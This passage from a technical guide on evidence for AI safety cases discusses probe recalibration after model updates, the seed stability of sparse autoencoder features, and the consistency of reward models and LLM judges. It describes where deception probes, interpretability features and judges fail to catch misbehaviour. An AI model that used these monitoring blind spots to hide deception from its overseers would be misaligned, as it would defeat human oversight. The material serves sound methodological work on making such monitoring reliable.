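| Stored the same model with fewer bits | A spot check of the catch rate and the false alarm rate |
| Changed the model's weights and kept the probe and threshold | Both rates at the old threshold |
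| Reset the threshold | The catch rate at the new threshold, and the false alarm rate on harmless prompts that did not set it |
| Fitted a map to the old activations | The same two rates, after resetting the threshold |
| Retrained the probe | A complete new file claim, with fresh test answers |

Any content claim needs new evidence once the weights change, whichever repair the developer chose, because the claim was about the old model. The developer should also list the answers that the probe caught before the update and now misses. Even if the catch rate is 92% before and after the update, the list may show that the probe now misses one kind of deception it used to catch and catches another it used to miss.

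Old test answers may not be good enough for a probe that reads the model's responses, because the updated model will phrase its answers differently and may deceive in different ways. The developer therefore needs new answers from that model and new labels for them. In Duan's 12 comparisons, probes that read responses lost 0.082 in AUC after an update, and probes that read prompts lost 0.030.

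## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same data can give a dictionary of mostly new features, whereas retraining a linear probe gives practically the same probe. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in seed and found that they shared only 30% of their features. Other studies report much higher figures, partly because they count matches differently. A developer that cites a feature as evidence about its model therefore needs to know how researchers compare two dictionaries.

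### How training fills the dictionary

An SAE's encoder computes the $m$ coefficients of the weighted sum introduced earlier, and its decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$a = \sigma(Wx + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W$ determines how strongly feature $i$ responds to the activation. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training then minimises, on average over many activations,

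$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A popular variant, TopK, omits the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation.

The loss does not depend on the order of the features, so feature 12 in one run may be feature 9,000 in another, which is harmless. The loss also isn't convex, which is more serious because different starting weights can lead to dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well with different directions. Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK makes this worse, because a coefficient jumps to zero as soon as its feature drops out of the top $k$.

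### Matching features across runs

Researchers pair up features by the direction they add. The usual measure is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i^\top d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Many studies count a match at 0.7 or above, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. Chance alone almost never produces this. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the best of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by rotating one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. Not one pair reached 0.7.

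Researchers can match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features.

The percentage of features that count as shared can depend heavily on whether the encoder has to match as well as the decoder, so it means little unless the matching rule is reported with it. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if the encoder and the decoder both pair it with the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a strict rule of this kind and a looser one to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but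 fewer than 2% passed the strict rule.

Two features can also add the same direction but respond to different inputs. Lim and colleagues found that matched features in language models mostly fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ran a more demanding test on vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations. Li removed a feature from the encoder's activations, separately removed its one-to-one match found by an SAE trained with another seed, and compared how each removal changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

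Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. These figures include pairs with very poor matches, so the low end isn't surprising. The rule Li fitted to predict which pairs would pass is more useful. It required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, and was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. If this carries over to language models, a match at 0.7 is far too weak to show that removing either feature would have the same effect.

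### How many features reappear

The 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from TopK SAEs with 131,000 features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. SAEs with more features or a larger $k$ overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which may partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 reported more than 90% overlap. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK SAEs more consistent, so the ranking is not settled.

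Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a model using that description could usually predict when it fired. Its assigned partner in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description involving single characters.

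Gerasimov and colleagues measured each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, and changed only the starting weights. For each feature in one of these SAEs, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

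The mean rate was about 0.75, which implies that two of these SAEs share about three quarters of their features on average. The comparable figures from Paulo and Belrose are 30% and 42%. The looser matching rule and smaller dictionary probably explain part of the gap. The SAEs were also trained on activations from different models and from different parts of those models.

The mean hides a split between the many features that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, with relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. For what appears to be the same setting, they report 52% stable and 10% unstable in one place and 45% and 8% in another. By either set of figures, well over a thousand features in the dictionary were practically unique to their run.

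Their comparison of SAE types on the same layer shows what stability costs:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

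The penalty version has almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions are clearly worse. JumpReLU reconstructs as well as the best TopK autoencoder and has a third of its share of unstable features, but it uses more features per token.

A developer can't safely assume that a published stability rate applies to their own autoencoder. Across models, layers and dictionary sizes, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in the largest dictionary for one layer of Pythia 160M. On Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features recurred in all three seeds with $k = 64$, but only 3% with $k = 256$, where most features had almost stopped firing. More training did not eliminate unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

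These rates probably overstate how often an independent team would find the same feature. Each of the three groups trained all its SAEs on the same data in the same order, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this likely makes features easier to match. The largest model in any of these studies is Llama 3 8B, so there is little basis for estimating the rate in a frontier model.

### What the unstable features are

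A developer could discard unstable features if they were pure noise, so Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much they matter by masking them, which means setting their coefficients to zero before the decoder rebuilds the activation. They masked either $N$ random stable features or $4N$ random unstable ones, using more unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). They then measured how much variance the SAE still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given the resulting reconstruction.

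Masking the unstable features did little harm on either measure, even when four times as many were masked. Masking the stable features did much more harm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on expressions of uncertainty.

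This is only partly encouraging for anyone who wants to cite a feature for deception. Such a feature sounds more like the stable kind, but the masking test measures average effects over ordinary text. A feature that fires only when a model is about to deceive someone would barely change that average, however important it was. It would also be rare in most training data, and rare features are more often unstable.

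Many unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose run A finds three features $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ at right angles to one another, and run B finds

$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2d_1 + 2d_2 - d_3), \quad e_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3), \quad e_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2d_1 - d_2 + 2d_3)$$

These are also at right angles to one another. The highest cosine between any $d$ and any $e$ is 0.67, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so they can describe the same activations.

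To look for this in real dictionaries, Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions of run A's unstable features and found the $r$-dimensional subspace that captured most of them. They then calculated how much of run B's unstable features lay within it:

$$\frac{\lVert P_A X_B\rVert^2}{\lVert X_B\rVert^2}$$

Here $X_B$ contains the directions from run B, and $P_A$ projects them onto the subspace from run A. Subspaces from one run fit the unstable features of other runs well, even though the individual features did not match. On an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they shared was partly reproducible.

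The real subspaces are large, however, with the unstable directions effectively occupying about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions (59% to 65%). A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of an arbitrary direction's squared length, compared with 0.4% for a three-dimensional one. The finding explains why features fail to reappear, but a developer can't use it to find where in that region the model represents deception. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

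### One feature, three retrainings

Suppose a developer finds a feature that fires on deceptive answers, trains three more SAEs with new seeds, and finds a match in all three. The observed reappearance rate is 100%, but the 95% lower bound from the earlier formula for a clean record is $0.05^{1/3}$, or 37%. If one of the three runs lacked the feature, the bound would be 14%. If every run has a match, it takes 29 runs to raise the bound to 90%.

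For a small SAE, 29 runs are practical. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports about 13 minutes per run on one high-end graphics processor, so 29 runs would take about six hours. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 20 times as much data, and SAEs for a frontier model would need far more compute.

The bound of 0.37 is also pessimistic because it doesn't account for what the developer knows about other features. Suppose half the features in the dictionary reappear in every retraining, a tenth never do, and the rest have reappearance rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, which roughly resembles the split in GPT-2. Features that matched in three out of three retrainings would then have an average chance of about 97% of matching in the next. This calculation applies only if the feature is typical of its dictionary, and a developer that searched thousands of features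 for one that seems to represent deception may well have picked an unusual one. The developer would also need more than three retrainings to learn the distribution of rates.

Lim and colleagues offer a first check that doesn't require retraining. They used six statistics from a single run, such as how strongly a feature fires and how close it lies to its neighbours in the dictionary, to predict which features would reappear. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, which surprised the researchers. The check is good enough to decide which features to examine more closely, but a developer should not cite it in place of retraining.

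### Proposed cures

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with the 16,384 features that had the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Its automatic explanations scored slightly better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts. The reappearance rates of some features fell during the further training, so a developer should measure them again at the end. Pooling seems the most convincing remedy so far, although it requires retraining, which a developer might hope to avoid.

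**Weight regularisation.** Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Under the strict matching rule, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. At $k = 40$, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Steering the model with a surviving feature worked in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%, counting only features that received a valid explanation. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

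**Aligned training.** In an ordinary SAE, a feature can respond to one direction and add quite a different one. Brzozowski and Chung rule out the worst cases by requiring that each encoder row $w_i$ and its decoder direction $d_i$ satisfy $w_i^\top d_i = 1$. They let training choose a free vector $v_i$ and then set

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i^\top d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\, d_i$$

which meets the condition for any $v_i$. On Gemma 2 2B, the dictionaries from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than those of standard SAEs. Reconstruction improved too, and almost no features died. The method costs practically nothing, but the evidence on stability comes from a chart for one layer of one model, and no independent group appears to have reproduced it.

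*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each dictionary direction to a weighted average of real activations, or something close to one. In practice, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres that summarise the data, which it finds with k-means. On the vision model DINOv2, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK.

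In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung attribute this gain to the starting point. The archetypal runs all started with identical dictionaries, made from the same cluster centres, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres. The table shows the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched features in two runs, so lower numbers mean more similar dictionaries.

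| SAE and starting point | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When training runs shared a starting point, the ordinary SAE was more consistent than the archetypal one. When archetypal SAEs for the language model started from random dictionaries instead, they moved closer together during training, but only to a distance of about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

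This is strong evidence that the shared start explains most of the reported stability, at least in the settings tested. Those settings were narrow, with pictures of rabbits for the vision model and a single layer of Pythia 160M. Brzozowski and Chung, who developed a rival method called aligned training, did not tune the archetypal method for these settings. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The archetypal method may still be useful because it keeps features close to real data.

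The dispute matters for audit files because giving training runs the same starting point, like repeating a run exactly, can make any SAE look reproducible. Runs can also share a starting point by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. A developer that uses cluster centres should recompute them for each replication, with a new seed and preferably new data.

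### Features from a model that has learned nothing

An SAE can produce features with convincing explanations even from an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the scores for automatic explanations and for reconstruction were similar to those from trained models.

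Sparse autoencoders can find features with good explanations even in a random network, probably because the network still gives different words different activations. A feature can therefore fire reliably on one word without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine control.

Gerasimov and colleagues applied this control to reappearance rates, using SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Some explanations again scored highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply, so reappearance rates revealed a failure that explanation scores did not. A stable feature still may not reflect something the model learned, because a feature that tracks a very common word could in principle recur in both trained and random models. For a feature that matters to a safety case, the developer should check whether an SAE trained on a random copy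 of the model contains a feature that fires on the same texts.

### What a file can say about a feature

Even if the feature behind a content claim has no match in other runs, the finding may not be an accident. The table suggests what to cite in each case, based on inference from the studies above rather than an established standard.

| Result of the replications | What the file can cite |
|---|---|
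| The feature reappears in nearly every run, fires on the same texts, and has the same effect when removed | The feature |
| No single feature matches, but the relevant features span the same small subspace in each run | The subspace |
| Neither the feature nor a small subspace reappears | One dictionary's feature, as a lead for further tests |

For a feature, the file should give the number of matches and comparisons, the matching rule, and what the developer varied between runs. "The feature reappeared in 29 of 29 SAEs (decoder cosine at least 0.7, new starting weights and new training texts)" is a much stronger claim than "the feature is stable".

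For a subspace, the file should also give the number of dimensions, the overlap between runs, and the overlap expected for a random subspace of the same size. An overlap of 90% is much more impressive for three dimensions than for 500. The developer can't assume that one feature's label applies to the whole subspace and has to test the label again, for example by removing the entire subspace from the activations and checking whether the model's deceptive behaviour changes. The label still needs independent support, whether it describes a single feature or a subspace.

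Absence claims are harder to support. According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers hoped that SAEs would list all of a model's features, which might make it possible to verify that a model will never lie. Their results argue against treating any dictionary as a complete list. If a relevant feature has reappearance rate $p$, the chance that at least one of $R$ independent SAEs contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

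Five SAEs give 97% when $p = 0.5$ but only 23% when $p = 0.05$, where reaching 95% takes 59 SAEs. These percentages are upper limits on $h$, the probability from the earlier formula that a search would find the problem.

When pooling features from several runs, a developer that wants reliable content claims can keep only the features that reappear most often. A developer looking for something hidden should also keep the rare ones, since the feature it needs may have appeared in only one run.

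Even a complete pool would leave gaps, because the main GPT-2 SAEs failed to reconstruct about 11% of the variance in the activations, and a search through their features can't reveal anything that lies only in that remainder. A developer should therefore also train probes for the suspected behaviour on the raw activations, since these probes don't depend on the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large comparison in which probes built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over good probes on raw activations.

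## Do reward models and evaluation judges score the same way twice?

Reward models and judges usually keep their average accuracy when a developer retrains or reruns them, but their scores for particular texts can change. For a reward model, these differences matter most once the developer trains another model to maximise its scores. Even if a judge has no seed to change, its verdicts can change with a second sample, a reworded prompt or a newer version of the underlying model. A safety case may quote a rate taken directly from a judge's verdicts, so a small change in the judge's errors can look like a change in the model under test.

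### What the training of a reward model leaves open

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the training of a reward model minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt. If the model added 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracted 3 from every score for another, its loss would stay the same. Two retrained reward models can therefore give very different raw scores while agreeing on every comparison. A file that cites an average raw score, or sets an alarm threshold on one, relies on a number that the training data do not determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding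 a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The main finding about reward models and seeds also comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and which sample of the web text the model saw.

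The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with the raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed much more when they had to choose among many responses. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 responses, two such reward models picked different responses more than half the time. This was true at every model size, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

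Some of these disagreements could be harmless, because several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. It is more worrying that reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them. Reward models that shared its pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed gave higher scores than those from other runs, so a developer that varied only the fine-tuning seed would have underestimated the problem. Larger reward models had the same gap.

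As reinforcement learning trained a language model to maximise one reward model's scores, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank its responses, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. D'Amour and colleagues had found that equally accurate models can diverge on unusual inputs, and here the training produces such inputs.

Averaging the scores of several reward models improved best-of-$n$ selection on the Reddit task. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when five with different fine-tuning seeds did, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds. Averaging did not remove errors that all five shared, such as scoring answers too highly when they were formatted as lists.

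These reward models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over. The greater importance of pretraining does fit what Kwok and colleagues later found, that fine-tuning is generally less sensitive to small changes than training from scratch. A frontier developer can't repeat its pretraining just to check a reward model, but it can fine-tune a second one from a different base model. This changes more than the seed, so a disagreement between the two reward models would not show that chance was the cause, but it would show that the preference data alone do not determine the scores.

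### Which claims depend on the reward model

| Claim in the file | Does it need another reward model? |
|---|---|
| "The released model gave harmful answers to 12 of 10,000 test prompts." | No. The test measures the released model directly, whatever process trained it. |
| "Our reward model agrees with raters on 71% of comparisons." | No. This file claim needs fresh comparisons. |
| "Training raised the model's harmlessness score." | Yes, if the score comes from the reward model that the developer trained against. |
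| "Our training method produces models that rarely give harmful answers." | Yes. The developer has to retrain the reward model and then the main model, several times. |

For the claim about the harmlessness score, the second reward model should preferably also be trained on different preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their optimised models with a larger reward model trained on the same data, and with PaLM 2, a language model they only prompted. Scoring with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

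The claim about the training method takes by far the most resources to support. A developer can avoid making that claim by testing each released model directly and promising nothing about models it has not trained yet.

### Prompted judges and trained judges

A prompted judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its instructions, the order of the two responses it compares, the random sampling of its output, and the model version. A trained judge has all these sources of variation too, and its weights also depend on the training seed and the sample of labelled examples it was trained on.

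Reward models are a reasonable guide to how a new seed affects a trained judge, since the two are technically similar. For one task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on labelled single examples to grade whether a summary was consistent with its source. These reward models are effectively trained judges, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.2 points across the 25 copies at each model size.

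### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two responses was better. Each model judged each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The median was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because many pairs produced almost unanimous verdicts. For 28% of pairs, however, more than 20% of verdicts went against the majority. If a judge gives the minority verdict 20% of the time, two runs will disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8$).

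These figures are probably too pessimistic for most evaluations. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, and both judges are old models. The order of the two responses also varied at random between runs, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever response came first, so some verdicts may have changed because the order did.

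Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces the noise from sampling. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 runs for the least stable pairs. But even the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested when Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge always outputs its most probable token, reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

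Repeatability also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each and measured each one's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, alpha ranged from 0.265 for Llama 3.1 to 0.563 for Qwen 3, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, Qwen 3 came close to 0.8, the usual mark for good agreement. A developer should therefore measure repeatability on its own task instead of citing a figure from another task.

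Much of this noise cancels in an average. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. A stable average is also of little use when a single verdict matters, such as one that decides whether an alarming transcript goes to a human reviewer.

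### Agreement with other judges and with people

A judge can repeat the same wrong verdict every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports separately how often a judge repeats its own score and how well its scores match human ratings.

Different judges often disagree about safety. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages. Agreement was low and varied by safety criterion. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a GPT-based and a Llama-based judge on the outputs of 16 small language models. The two agreed well on clear-cut outputs but diverged on ambiguous ones, which weaker models produced more often. Agreement measured on a stronger model's outputs may therefore not hold for a weaker model's.

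A judge can agree with human labels in most cases and still mislabel every risky one. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge matched the author's safety-risk label in 72.2% of cases, but always giving the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge mislabelled all 11 cases that the author had marked as risky. This was a small pilot in which one person wrote and labelled the items, but it shows why researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa here was 0.14. The two judges in Yagubyan's experiment agreed on 76% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.51.

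Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of transcripts in which a model misbehaves and passes 98% of harmless ones. If half the transcripts contain misbehaviour, the judge agrees with the true labels 94% of the time and kappa is 0.88. If only 1% do, agreement rises to 97.9% but kappa falls to 0.46, even though the judge's error rates are unchanged. A file should therefore give the judge's error rates on misbehaving and harmless transcripts separately, along with the number of transcripts of each kind.

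A judge's reported error rate can rest on very few examples. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in the physical world, two experts graded 400 responses and settled their disagreements. GPT-5 agreed with them most closely. In one part of the test, it wrongly passed 5.9% of the responses that the experts had failed, which is 3 of 51. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 16%.

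### When the human labels are uncertain too

People also disagree on questions without a clear answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% among scores that the researchers gave with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

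In 60% of pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. When two proposals answered the same prompt, models seemed to focus too much on how well each one answered it.

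With 92 pairs, a judge guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The real range is probably wider, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. The benchmark can therefore show that these models do worse than the researchers, but it can't reliably rank the models. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used very few tokens, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

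A developer that uses a judge for open-ended questions should report how often people agree with one another on the same items. A judge that matches people 75% of the time is about as good as anyone could be if people agree with one another 77% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $\theta$ of transcripts. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of misbehaving transcripts that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of harmless ones that it passes. It will then flag a share

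$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ estimated from human-labelled examples.

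The table shows what happens when a developer replaces its judge with one that has a slightly lower specificity. The numbers are invented.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Observed rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with the judge's own specificity | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Corrected with the old judge's specificity | 1.0% | 2.1% |

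The observed rate of misbehaviour has risen by a third, although the model hasn't changed. A developer that applied the old judge's correction to the new judge's results would conclude that misbehaviour had doubled. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all transcripts are harmless, so a small increase in how often the judge wrongly flags them can add as many flags as there are real cases.

For the same reason, the correction is only as good as the estimate of the specificity. If the judge grades $n$ transcripts and people have labelled $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ misbehaving examples, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

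$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

With the old judge, 10,000 graded transcripts, and labels for 1,000 harmless and 100 misbehaving examples, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2%. Uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for almost 90% of the variance, so grading more transcripts would hardly narrow the interval.

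The developer might do better without the judge. If people labelled 1,100 random transcripts directly, the standard error would be only 0.30 points. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge beats direct labelling with the same number of human labels. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity does so only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even if it can grade unlimited transcripts. At a true rate of 1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to exceed 99%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

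For rare misbehaviour, combining the judge with human review works better than using either alone. The old judge flags 288 of the 10,000 transcripts, few enough for people to read them all. They would confirm about 90, or 0.9% of all transcripts, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity gives 1%. If the developer estimates the sensitivity from 100 known cases, the standard error is about 0.11 percentage points, for a total of 388 human labels. The judge's specificity then affects only how much people have to read. The method assumes that the known cases are about as easy to spot as the real ones. If the judge misses a larger share of the real ones, the estimate will be too low.

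### A frozen judge can still change its error rates

The correction works even if misbehaviour is more common among the labelled examples than in the test set, so a developer can collect extra cases of it. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. They may differ if the transcripts come from different models, because a judge may detect one model's misbehaviour more reliably than another's.

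*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with the denominator of the correction, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could have been due to chance.

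Using the same correction for both models can therefore do more harm than good. In one subject, it made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Because the correction divides by $J$, any mismatch between the models has a larger effect when the judge is poor.

In the worked example, the specificity could have fallen from 0.98 to 0.97 with the judge frozen if a new version of the tested model wrote longer or stranger answers. A developer that compares two versions of its model should therefore label examples from each and report $J$ for both, with the difference and its interval. Fiedler warns that the two versions can share one correction only if that interval includes zero, but that this is not sufficient, since the set of labels may be too small to detect a real difference.

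### What the file should freeze

To let someone else repeat a judge's verdicts, or understand why they changed, a file needs:

- The exact version of the judge model. A general product name is not enough, because the vendor may later use it for a newer model.
- The complete prompt, including the grading instructions and the order in which responses appear.
- The sampling settings, the number of votes per transcript, and the rules for ties and unreadable answers.
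- The threshold that turns a score into a verdict, such as the 6 out of 10 in Anthropic's assessment of evaluation awareness.
- Every transcript and every individual verdict, as well as the totals.
- The human-labelled examples, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them.
- For a trained judge, the weights, training data, code and seed.

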